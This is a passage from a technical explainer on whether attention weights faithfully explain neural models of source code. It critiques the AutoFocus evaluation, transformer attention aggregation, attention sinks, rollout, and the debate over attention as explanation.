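The confidence drop is the old confidence minus the new one. The mean attention score is 0.20 and the mean drop is 0.12. To get the Pearson correlation, one subtracts these means and compares the deviations:

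$$r = \frac{\sum_s (a_s - 0.20)(d_s - 0.12)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_s - 0.20)^2 \; \sum_s (d_s - 0.12)^2}} = \frac{0.0665}{\sqrt{0.085 \times 0.0694}} \approx 0.87$$

This is an excellent result by the standard of the AutoFocus evaluation, but counting nodes without using the network would have done slightly better, since the number of nodes has a correlation of 0.90 with the drop. The score per node hardly varies, and its correlation with the drop is only 0.30. If every node had the same weight, the five scores would be 0.06, 0.11, 0.14, 0.31 and 0.38, which are close to the scores in the table.

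Even with a correlation of 0.87, the map gets the most important statement wrong. It shades E darkest, but deleting D does more damage.

Statement size could explain the reported correlation of 0.65, although none of this shows that it does. Bui and colleagues report no control for it. They could have calculated the correlation between node count and confidence drop, compared the drop with the average weight per node, or repeated the analysis with equal weights to see how far the correlation fell.

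A long statement may affect the network's output more, since it supplies more of the vectors that the pooling layer averages. If so, a score that rises with statement length is faithful, but a programmer learns little from it because anyone can see which statements are long.

*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) includes the kind of comparison that AutoFocus lacks. It tests a network that represents an image as a graph and computes attention weights between its nodes. It removes the nodes in three orders: highest attention first, lowest attention first, and random. Removing high-attention nodes reduced confidence about five times as much as random removal did, while removing low-attention nodes had less effect than random removal. Each step removes one node, so the larger effect can't simply come from removing more nodes. A similar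 test for programs would compare the effect of deleting each high-scoring statement with the effect of deleting random statements of about the same size.

### Why the two measurements are related

In a pooling network, attention scores and changes in confidence are mathematically related, although Bui and colleagues compute them separately and describe them as independently derived metrics.

Let $A$ be the total attention weight of the nodes in a deleted statement, and let $\bar{h}$ be the average of their vectors, weighted by attention. Suppose for the moment that the deletion doesn't change the vectors of the remaining nodes. Their weights still have to sum to 1, so each one grows by a factor of $1/(1-A)$. The new program vector $y'$ is then

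$$y' = \frac{y - A\bar{h}}{1 - A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y' - y = \frac{A}{1 - A}\,(y - \bar{h})$$

The size of the change depends on the statement's attention score $A$ through the factor $A/(1-A)$, which is 0.053 for a score of 0.05 and 0.67 for a score of 0.40. If the average vectors of two statements with these scores are equally far from $y$, deleting the higher-scoring one moves the program vector almost 13 times as far.

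This supports using attention maps for these networks, because it gives a reason to expect that high-scoring statements usually have large effects. It also means that a positive correlation is weak evidence that the network has learned which statements matter. Even if all nodes had equal weights, $A$ would be the statement's share of the nodes, so long statements would score high, and the same formula would make them influential.

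The formula also suggests that the correlation stays well below 1 because a statement's effect depends on $y - \bar{h}$ as well as on its attention score. If the statement's average vector is the same as the program vector, deleting it changes nothing, however high its score. If the vectors differ, the deletion may raise the probability of the correct class, as it did for the `if` node in the earlier four-node example. In a graph network, deletion also cuts off messages that the remaining nodes would have received, which changes their vectors.

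Bui and colleagues think that AutoFocus is likely to work for many other networks and tasks. The deletion test probably would, since it only needs an input and an output. But the result for their graph network is weak evidence about networks without a final pooling layer, to which the formula doesn't apply.

### Three unclear points in the paper

One problem is the sign of the change in confidence. Bui and colleagues define it as

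$$\delta(s) = c(p'_s) - c(p)$$

which is the new confidence minus the old. If deleting a statement lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, $\delta$ is −0.30. Yet they also write that a higher $\delta$ may indicate a more important statement. Taken literally, their positive correlation would mean that the network pays most attention to the statements it can best do without. The five invented statements above would have a correlation of −0.87.

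They probably used the confidence drop, or ignored the sign. The editor view suggests this, since the statements with high attention scores and those with large changes look similar in it. The two options aren't equivalent, because ignoring the sign can make a statement that misleads the network look as important as one that helps it. Bui's thesis repeats both the formula and its interpretation, so it doesn't clear this up.

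The description of the weights is also inconsistent. The formula for the attention layer is a softmax, but in the passage on colours Bui and colleagues say that each node's score lies between 0 and 1 because they chose a sigmoid, which computes each score independently of the other nodes. With a sigmoid, twenty nodes that score 0.3 each would give their statement a score of 6, beyond the black end of the grey scale. A softmax would give most small statements in a long program scores close to 0, making them almost invisible. Either way, the editor presumably rescales the scores before it colours the text.

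The choice also affects the comparison with deletion, because the formula for $y' - y$ relies on weights that sum to 1, and sigmoid scores don't have to. If sigmoid scores mostly fell in a narrow range, their sums would depend heavily on the number of nodes.

The paper describes how AutoFocus deletes statements in two different ways. In the overview, it deletes each statement separately from the original program, so a program with 20 statements produces 20 altered versions. The later passage on greedy deletion says that the order and the backtracking limit the time spent on combinations of statements. That limit makes sense if AutoFocus tests combinations, since 20 statements have more than a million. Single deletions involve no combinations, so this passage seems to describe making each deletion on top of the earlier ones.

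An invented case shows how different the results could be. Suppose either of two statements is enough for the network to recognise the algorithm, and its confidence is as follows:

| Program | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 |
| Without A | 0.88 |
| Without B | 0.87 |
| Without A and B | 0.30 |

If AutoFocus deletes each statement separately from the complete program, deleting A causes a drop of 0.02 and deleting B causes a drop of 0.03, so neither statement seems important. If deletions accumulate and AutoFocus deletes A first, the drop is 0.02 for A and 0.60 for B. If it deletes B first, the large drop occurs when it deletes A. The correlation between the same attention scores and the drops would therefore depend on the order of deletion.

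Bui and colleagues probably computed the correlations by deleting one statement at a time, since they list this among the limits of the work and the thesis reports that only one-by-one deletion had been implemented. If so, the test misses any code that matters only in combination, like A and B in this example.

### Unfamiliar programs

The graph network was trained on complete files, so after a deletion it may have to classify code that was rare or absent in its training data, such as a loop without a body or a swap without its temporary variable. Its confidence may fall because the deleted statement was evidence for the algorithm or because the remaining tree is unusual, and the confidence drop doesn't distinguish between these causes.

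The problem is worst when the deleted statement is an outer loop. The network can only classify code as one of ten sorting algorithms, so it must divide its probability among them even when the method is empty. If it happens to give "bubble sort" a high probability for very small trees, deleting the outer loop of a bubble sort, and with it the whole algorithm, will hardly reduce that probability. AutoFocus would then treat the loop as unimportant.

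A graph network's predictions can also change when an edit doesn't affect what the program does. In Bui's tests on C programs from 104 classes, inserting an unused text variable changed 11.89% of a graph network's predictions, and swapping two independent statements changed 10.48%. The AutoFocus evaluation used a different network, but the result suggests that some confidence changes have little to do with the meaning of the deleted statement.

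One way to check for such effects is to alter the input in several ways and see whether the results agree. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) replaces the important region of an image with a constant colour, random noise or a blur. On 5,000 images, all three quickly reduced the network's score for the object, so the effect didn't depend on one kind of damage. AutoFocus only deletes statements, but it could also replace a statement with a harmless one of similar size, which would help with the size problem too.

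Later work on code has focused more on the altered programs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) looks for changes to a program that alter a model's output but keep the program realistic and plausible, and tests this approach on three transformer models.

### Limits and follow-up

Bui and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It covers only algorithm classification, and they suggest also testing on bug prediction, code search and summarisation. They also suggest scoring other units, from single expressions to whole files, and deleting several elements at once to find the least code the network needs. They propose adding other attribution methods to AutoFocus, such as those based on gradients, but don't compare attention with any of them.

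They also say that tests with real programmers would show more convincingly whether the scores match what people consider important. The correlation involves no readers, so it can't show whether the scores match people's judgments or that the maps speed up reading.

The thesis, finished in August 2020, contains a plan for such a test. Bui wanted to ask people to mark the parts of a program that make it, for example, a bubble sort, and compare their marks with the code AutoFocus highlights. This test would measure plausibility, so it couldn't replace the deletion test.

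The thesis repeats the mean of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.26, and adds no new measurements of AutoFocus. Bui's list of *Publications*, which runs to 2025, includes the 2019 paper under "New Ideas Papers" but no later paper on AutoFocus. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication either.

A later study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, found that perturbation-based methods agreed best with programmers' attention among the methods it compared, and that participants preferred them. This favours measuring the effect of deleting statements over using attention scores. The study used language models that write code, so its findings may not hold for a network that classifies sorting algorithms. If they do, programmers might have found the right-hand view in the AutoFocus editor, coloured by changes in confidence, more useful than the attention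 map on the left.

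## Getting one score per token from a transformer

A pooling network produces one list of weights per program, whereas a transformer produces hundreds or thousands of tables of weights. Whoever draws the map must reduce these tables to one score per token, and different ways of doing this give different maps of the same program from the same model.

### Queries, keys and values

In a pooling network, a single learned vector $a$ sets the relevance of every element. In self-attention, each token has its own version of that vector. The network multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses the weights to average the values:

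$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the dot products from growing with $d$. The network uses the queries and keys only to compute the weights. It then averages the values with those weights to get $z_i$, which goes into the new vector of token $i$.

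For a program of four tokens, $A$ is a table with four rows and four columns. Row $i$ contains the weights that the network used to update token $i$, and these weights sum to 1. Column $j$ contains the weight that token $j$ received in each of the four updates.

Encoders such as BERT and its counterpart for code, CodeBERT, fill in the whole table. Models that write code are usually decoders, which apply a causal mask, so a token's row has nonzero weights only for that token and the ones before it. The first row of a decoder's table therefore has a single weight of 1, followed by zeros.

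### Heads and layers

A transformer computes several such tables in parallel, one per head. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that some heads in BERT give most of their weight to separators, some to the token at a fixed distance, and some spread it over the whole sentence. A few matched grammar closely, for example by linking direct objects to their verbs.

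The network joins the outputs of the heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the token's old vector. This addition is called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, which completes one layer. The next layer repeats the procedure with the new vectors.

CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 tables. CodeParrot, a decoder that writes Python, has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 tables. For a program of 200 tokens, CodeParrot's causal mask leaves 20,100 weights in each table, about 24 million in total. A map needs only 200 scores, one per token.

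### Which weights to combine

The most inclusive option is to average a token's attention weight over all layers and heads, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do for CodeBERT in *Diet Code Is Healthy*. Other researchers use only the first layer because they think it reflects individual words, while some add up all layers to capture relationships between distant tokens. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* describes these practices, reports no consensus, and tries the first layer, the last layer and all layers.

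The choice of layer can change the map considerably. When scores came from the first layer of the model CodeGen-2.7B, 9.8% of the five highest-scoring tokens were ones that programmers had marked as important, compared with 33.8% when scores came from the last layer.

Heads can be combined by adding or averaging their weights. Both give the same ranking of tokens, and both can hide a specialised head. If one of 25 heads puts a weight of 0.90 on the `>` in bubble sort and the other 24 put 0.01 there, the average is 0.046, so the map shows a pale `>` even if that one head decides the label. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows four heads in Gemma-3-4B whose average would describe none of them. One concentrates on the first token, another puts its weight on the current token, a third spreads it evenly and a fourth has a few scattered peaks.

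One also has to choose between rows and columns. Every row sums to 1, so the total attention a token gives is the same for all tokens and can't serve as a score. A map can show a single row, which makes sense if the output depends on one token's vector. A classifier built on BERT typically uses only the final vector of a marker at the start of the input, and a decoder predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Adding up each column gives the total attention a token received, but this includes weights used to update many tokens that may have little to do with the output.

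For a decoder, the result also depends on which stage the rows come from. The model first processes the prompt and then generates one token at a time, and each new token adds a row to every table. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* scores the words of a prompt once with the rows from processing the prompt and once with the rows from generation. With its three choices of layer, this gives six maps of the same prompt.

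### Early tokens get more attention

Suppose a decoder has no preference among four tokens, so that each row divides its weight equally among the tokens it can include:

| Row | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Received in total | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

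The first token receives more than eight times as much attention as the last, although no row gives it more than an equal share. This is because it appears in four rows and the last token in only one, and the early rows divide their weight among fewer tokens. In a program of 1,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 7.49 for the first token, 0.69 for the 500th and 0.001 for the last. A map of these totals would shade the beginning of every file, whatever the code there does.

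Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, found this bias in methods that save memory by discarding the tokens with the least accumulated attention. They prove that the expected total falls from each token to the next by the weight that the earlier token is expected to put on itself, which is 1, 0.50 and 0.33 in the table. The proof treats queries and keys as independent random numbers, so it leaves out the effect of content. Content can counteract the trend in real text, but the totals still fell along a 3,600-token text in one head of LLaMA2. A method that relied on these totals discarded a disproportionate number of tokens after position 1,500.

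Dividing each total by the number of rows that include the token doesn't solve the problem. The scores become 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, because early rows divide their weight among fewer tokens. One could first multiply each weight by the number of tokens its row covers, then average. Every token in the example would then score exactly 1, and in a real program a score above 1 would mean more than an equal share.

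Gu and colleagues instead add up only the most recent rows, which gives all earlier tokens the same number of terms. With just the last row of the table, every token scores 0.25. Scores from the writing stage also have the same number of terms for each token when the map shows only the prompt, because every generated token comes after the whole prompt.

*Compactor* (2025), another method for saving memory, removes the causal mask and recomputes the attention weights before adding them up. This treats all positions alike, but the model did not use these weights to produce its output. A map based on them would show the weights its queries and keys would produce without the mask.

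Encoders don't have this bias because they don't use a causal mask. If CodeBERT spread its attention equally, every token would receive a total of 1.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a disproportionate amount of attention even though they carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. Full stops and newlines can also be sinks.

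A common explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to 1. A head that links verbs to their objects, for example, has no relevant token to attend to when it updates a comma, but it must still distribute its full weight. If most of that weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the comma's vector hardly changes. In a decoder, the first token is well suited to this role because it is the only one that every row can include.

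The choice of layer affects how strongly a map shows the sink. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, and later layers concentrate on the first token. In BERT, the sink shifts across layers from the marker at the start of the input to the separator, and then to full stops and commas.

A sink can make the rest of a map nearly invisible. If the first token has an average weight of 0.80, `>` has 0.06 and `i` has 0.02, an editor that gives 0.80 the darkest shade will show the other two at 7.5% and 2.5% of full strength. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest raises `>` to 0.30 and `i` to 0.10, which is enough for a reader to see. Leaving it out is easy to justify when it is a marker that isn't part of the program, but some models receive no such marker, and the sink may then be the first word of the code, such as `public` or `def`.

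Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, give an example of how much a sink can distort an average. They measured how attention, averaged over all heads and layers, changes with the distance between two tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention was 87% lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at a distance of 5, but at exactly 100 tokens it was 3.7 times the level at distance 5. They explain that some measurements at distance 100 had landed on the first token, and they excluded that distance from their analysis.

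Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between the attention it receives and what it contributes, but removing one can still do harm. They report that language models can fail catastrophically when a system drops the first tokens from memory to save space. The attention weight on those tokens then shifts to others, whose vectors do carry content. A deletion test could therefore rate the first token as highly influential even though almost none of its content reaches the output. Anyone comparing such a test with an attention map should treat the first token separately.

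Some newer models have weaker sinks. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs surplus attention. Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a gate, a number that depends on the input and can reduce the output to almost nothing. Methods for making attention maps may not carry over to these models. In a gated model, a token can have a high weight while the gate blocks most of the head's output, and a map of the weights would not show this. Sinks are also harder to measure in newer models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different measure for GPT-OSS and reports that Qwen3.6 has no single persistent layer where sinks form.

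### Multiplying weights by vector length

Sinks are an extreme case of the mismatch between weight and vector length that `>` and `t` illustrated earlier. Suppose a code model processes the tokens `if`, `x` and `;`, and a transformed vector is what a token adds to the output before its weight is applied:

| Token | Mean weight | Length of transformed vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
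| `x` | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| `;` | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

A map of the weights would shade the semicolon darkest, whereas a map of the products would shade `x` darkest and the semicolon only slightly darker than `if`.

Multiplying by length in this way is called norm-weighted attention, and Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT. The score of token $j$ in the update of token $i$ is the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the head's part of the output matrix. Because $f$ differs between heads, the score has to be calculated separately for each head before the heads are combined, so the table's mean weights are a simplification.

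The correction matters most for common tokens. In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the vector's length. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the vectors, which a map of attention weights doesn't show. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this on English text, but something similar might hold for semicolons and brackets, which are extremely common in code.

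In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) applied the method to CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The markers at the start and end of the input had higher average attention weights than any kind of code token. When the weights were multiplied by vector length, the markers contributed less than identifiers and symbols such as brackets.

Saad and Sharma also tested which scores agree better with the syntax tree. They took all pairs of tokens whose score exceeded 0.3 and counted how many had the same parent in the tree. For Python, the best head in each layer reached the following percentages:

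| Layer | Attention weights | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Norm-weighted attention leads by a wide margin in layers 2, 4 and 5, while plain weights lead slightly in layers 3 and 7. The paper gives conflicting results for layer 10. In one sentence, norm-weighted attention leads by 59.5% to 57%, and in another, plain weights lead by 67.8% to 66.6%.

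The cutoff of 0.3 makes the comparison less clear than it looks. Attention weights in a row sum to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norm-weighted scores to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't impose this limit, so the two columns may include very different numbers of pairs. Saad and Sharma also don't report how often a simple rule, such as always choosing the next token, would find tokens with the same parent. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same expression, so this rule might do well.

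The study gives a good reason to include vector length when looking for syntax in CodeBERT. It doesn't test whether the resulting map is faithful. CodeBERT could represent the syntax tree accurately in layer 2 but make little use of it for a particular prediction. Length also leaves out a vector's direction, which decided the label in the earlier four-node example.

### Attention rollout

As in LeClair and colleagues' graph network, each layer mixes information between the tokens' vectors. A large weight on `;` in the last layer may mostly reflect information from `x` that earlier layers added to the vector for `;`.

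Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and combines the resulting table $\bar{A}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection. In the common version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, each gets half the weight. Multiplying the tables of all $L$ layers gives the rollout scores $R$:

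$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Suppose a decoder has two layers and its input is `x` and `;`. In the row for `;`, the average weights are 0.6 on `x` and 0.4 on `;` in the first layer, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. Including the residual connection changes them to 0.3 and 0.7 in the first layer, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. `x` contributes 0.1 to the final vector of `;` directly through the second layer. It also contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 through the vector of `;`, which has a share of 0.3 from `x` after the first layer. The rollout score of `x` is therefore 0.37, while a map of the last layer alone would show 0.20.

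In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout scores correlated better than raw attention with the effects of removing tokens and with gradient-based scores. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. They report that the computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens for attention flow and with the square for rollout. Doubling the length of a program would therefore multiply the computation by 16 for flow and by four for rollout, so only rollout is practical for long source files.

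Rollout simplifies heavily by assuming that tokens mix linearly, in proportion to their attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the value vectors, and it gives the residual connection the same share everywhere. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that terms like "influence" refer only to the rollout calculation, not to how the vectors inside the transformer change. Rollout also gives the same scores for every label, so it can't separate evidence for "bubble sort" from evidence for "selection sort".

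In a decoder, rollout can strengthen the position bias. If four tokens share attention equally in every layer, as in the earlier table, twelve layers of rollout give the first token 92% of the last token's score. The first token can only pass on its own content, so its share of the later tokens' scores grows with each layer and would approach 100% with enough layers.

Experiments with decoders have also produced odd results, though not exactly this one. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to models that generate text from images or from other text. On images, the scores were concentrated on the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about English passages, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output. The paper notes that Abnar and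 Zuidema designed rollout for encoder-based classifiers, not for models like these.

### From subtokens to code

All these methods score subtokens, but a map needs one score for each token a programmer sees, so the subtoken scores have to be combined. Suppose a tokenizer splits the name `swapElements` into three pieces with scores of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Their sum is 0.12 and their mean is 0.04. If the keyword `if` is a single subtoken with a score of 0.08, the name is darker than `if` when the map uses sums and paler when it uses means.

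Saad and Sharma use the mean, so a token's score doesn't depend on how many pieces it has. But for attention received, the mean loses part of the total. The name above received 0.12 of the attention in total. To merge a whole table so that every row still sums to 1, one has to add the columns of a name's pieces and average their rows.

The same choice arises when combining token scores into a score for each statement. AutoFocus adds up the weights, which gives long statements high scores. Taking the mean avoids this, but it can dilute the score of an important token in a long statement. If one token out of twenty scores 0.20 and the rest score 0.01, the statement's mean is about 0.02. A two-token statement scoring 0.03 per token would be shaded darker on the map.

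Zhang and colleagues tried to give important tokens more say. Their score for a statement $S$ is a weighted average,

$$a(S) = \sum_{t \in S} w(t)\, a(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the attention weight of token $t$. The factor $w(t)$ comes from applying softmax to the tokens' average attention weights over a large collection of code. This is supposed to penalise tokens that generally receive little attention. As printed, though, it has hardly any effect. The averages for Java tokens range from 0.00005 for `coverage` to 0.029 for `boolean`, and softmax turns such small numbers into almost equal factors. Even between these two extremes, they differ by only 3%. Unless Zhang and colleagues rescaled the averages first, their statement score is practically an ordinary mean.

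### Colours and cutoffs

Editors usually rescale scores before turning them into colours, often separately for each program. One common method maps the lowest score to 0 (white) and the highest to 1 (black). Scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 then become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 0.021, 0.020 and 0.019. The two maps look the same, even though the scores differ widely in the first program and barely at all in the second. With a fixed scale for all programs, the second map would be uniformly pale, which is more accurate but not much use to a reader.

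The wide range of scores is also a problem for a fixed scale. The average for `boolean` is more than 500 times that for `coverage`, so if `boolean` is black, `coverage` and many other tokens will look white. A logarithmic scale would make them visible but would make large differences look small. A numbered colour bar would show readers which scale a map uses.

Other maps highlight a fixed number of top tokens and leave the rest blank. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* tries the top 5, 10 and 20 in task descriptions that average 29.6 words, and shows the top 10 to participants in its user study. Such maps are easy to read, but they always contain the same number of highlights, even if attention is spread evenly. A top-10 map also highlights the tenth token but not the eleventh, even if their scores are nearly identical. With 20 highlights in a description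 of about 30 words, most of the text is marked, so it is hard to see which tokens stand out.

### TokenScope

*TokenScope* is a current tool that records what a decoder does while writing code and displays the results in a web browser. Users can choose the layer from a menu, and the tool shows a heat map for each head and one for the average of the heads.

For every generated token, TokenScope calculates the attention mass, which it describes as the average attention that the token receives from all later ones. For head $h$ and a sequence of $N$ tokens, the attention mass of token $i$ is

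$$AM_h(i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} A_h(j, i)$$

The sum leaves out the weight a token puts on itself, but the position bias remains. With equal attention over four tokens, the attention masses are 0.36, 0.19, 0.08 and 0. The divisor is $N-1$ for every token, although only the first token has $N-1$ tokens after it. The last token has none, so its attention mass is always 0. Dividing by $N-i$, the number of later tokens, would give 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, with no value for the last token. This would be a true average and would reduce the bias, but not remove it.

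A long prompt makes the rows more alike, since each one then covers many tokens. But the first of 50 generated tokens still has 49 terms in its sum, while the 49th has one. According to the paper, attention mass measures how much a token continues to influence later decisions, but it also partly measures how many tokens were generated after it.

TokenScope can group its measurements at five levels: single tokens, expressions, statements, lines and blocks. It uses a parser to find these units, then matches them with the model's subtokens. If a subtoken overlaps several units, it is assigned to the one with the highest priority in a fixed order that ranks identifiers above delimiters. A subtoken that contains both an opening bracket and the start of a name therefore counts entirely towards the name. This keeps the display tidy, but some of the attention counted towards names may belong to punctuation.

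The paper doesn't specify whether TokenScope adds or averages attention within a unit. For blocks, that choice could determine whether a long loop is the darkest part of the program or one of the palest.

Users can also replace a generated token and let the model continue from there. In one example, changing `return` to `print` produces a second version of the rest of the function. This is a quick way to check the map. If a token has a high attention mass but replacing it hardly changes the code that follows, the token probably had less influence than the map indicates.

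For now, TokenScope's structural analysis works only for Python and may fail on incomplete or invalid code. TokenScope also needs token probabilities and attention weights, so it can't be used with models whose providers keep the weights private. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* had the same problem with GPT-4 and could score prompts only by changing them and comparing the outputs.

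## Whether a high attention weight shows that the model relied on a token

The dispute over this question began in 2019 with models that classify English text. Most of these models pool an input into a single vector, as code2vec and the AutoFocus network do, so the arguments also apply to code, though the numerical results may not. Researchers test attention weights mainly by comparing them with other attribution methods.

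### Four other ways to score a token

Let $F(x)$ be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, such as the probability of "quicksort", and let $x_i$ be the vector with which token $i$ enters the network. For a program of 200 tokens, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Score of token $i$ | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\lVert \partial F / \partial x_i \rVert$ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
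| Input times gradient | $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Token masking | $F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$ | 201 forward |
| Shapley-value sampling | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \left[ F(S_k \cup \{i\}) - F(S_k) \right]$ | about 200 × $M$ forward |

The gradient measures how fast $F$ changes when the token's vector changes slightly. Input times gradient estimates how much $F$ would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming that $F$ changes linearly. Both are fast, but the backward run they need takes almost twice as much GPU memory as the forward run, according to *AtMan*.

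Token masking deletes a token or replaces it with a neutral one to produce the input $x_{\setminus i}$, then measures the drop in $F$. AutoFocus does this with whole statements.

Shapley-value sampling masks every token, then restores them one at a time in random order. A token's contribution is the rise in $F$ when it is restored, averaged over $M$ orders. In the formula, $S_k$ is the set of tokens restored before token $i$ in order $k$. With 25 orders, a program of 200 tokens takes about 5,000 model runs.

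A fifth method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at many points between an all-zero input and the real one, then multiplies the average by $x_i$. Its scores add up to the difference in $F$ between these two inputs, apart from a small error from using a limited number of points.

### Weak agreement with gradients and deletion

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Their main models use a recurrent encoder that processes the text in both directions before the pooling step, so each word's vector contains information about its neighbours. They also tested an averaging encoder, in which each vector depends on a single word.

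They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 therefore means that the lists agree on 72% of pairs. These are some of their average values:

| Texts | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Deletion, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
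| Negative sentences (SST) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Hospital records, acute anaemia | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Attention agrees only loosely with either measure when the model uses the recurrent encoder, but much better when it uses the averaging encoder. This suggests that mixing, which also affects the graph networks described earlier, is a large part of the problem. Deleting the word "waste" from a film review is different from removing its vector.

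Jain and Wallace point out that, for the recurrent encoder, gradients and deletion agree with each other better than either does with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25, though they don't treat either measure as the truth about a model. They compute the gradient score by taking the derivative with respect to a word's entry in the vocabulary, which makes the score the absolute value of input times gradient. They hold the attention weights fixed in this calculation, so a word that matters because it draws attention to another word would get too low a score.

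### Different weights, same prediction

The second test leaves the word vectors alone and changes only the weights. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. (For question answering, they allowed 0.05.)

The model gives a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention weights are high on "waste", but a search for alternative weights found a set that is high on "was" instead and gives the same probability. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

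A small example shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose a code model has a recurrent encoder, and three neighbouring tokens in bubble sort have vectors that each support the label "bubble sort" to a similar degree:

| Token | Support for the label | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| `a` | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| `if` | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 1.97 | 1.90 |

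In a model with two labels, these totals would correspond to probabilities of 87.8% and 87.0%. The map's darkest token moves from `>` to `a`, but the prediction hardly changes because the encoder has spread the evidence over all three vectors.

In some cases, changing the attention weights did change the output, for example when the model recognised diabetes in a hospital record. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few words are strong evidence for diabetes and no others can take their place.

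Text classifiers have few possible outputs, so the output can more easily stay the same when the attention weights change. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) ran a similar test on a German–English translation model that chooses each word from a vocabulary of 50,000. They shuffled the weights, made them equal, or removed the largest one. At least one of these changes preserved the output for 94% of end-of-sentence markers and 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words.

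The translation model can often predict a function word from the words it has already written, so the weights on the German sentence matter less. For content words, keeping only the vector with the largest weight preserved 83% of the output. Attention is therefore a better guide to some outputs than to others, even within one sentence. In code models, closing brackets could behave like function words and names like content words, but this experiment didn't include code.

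### Erasing the highest weights

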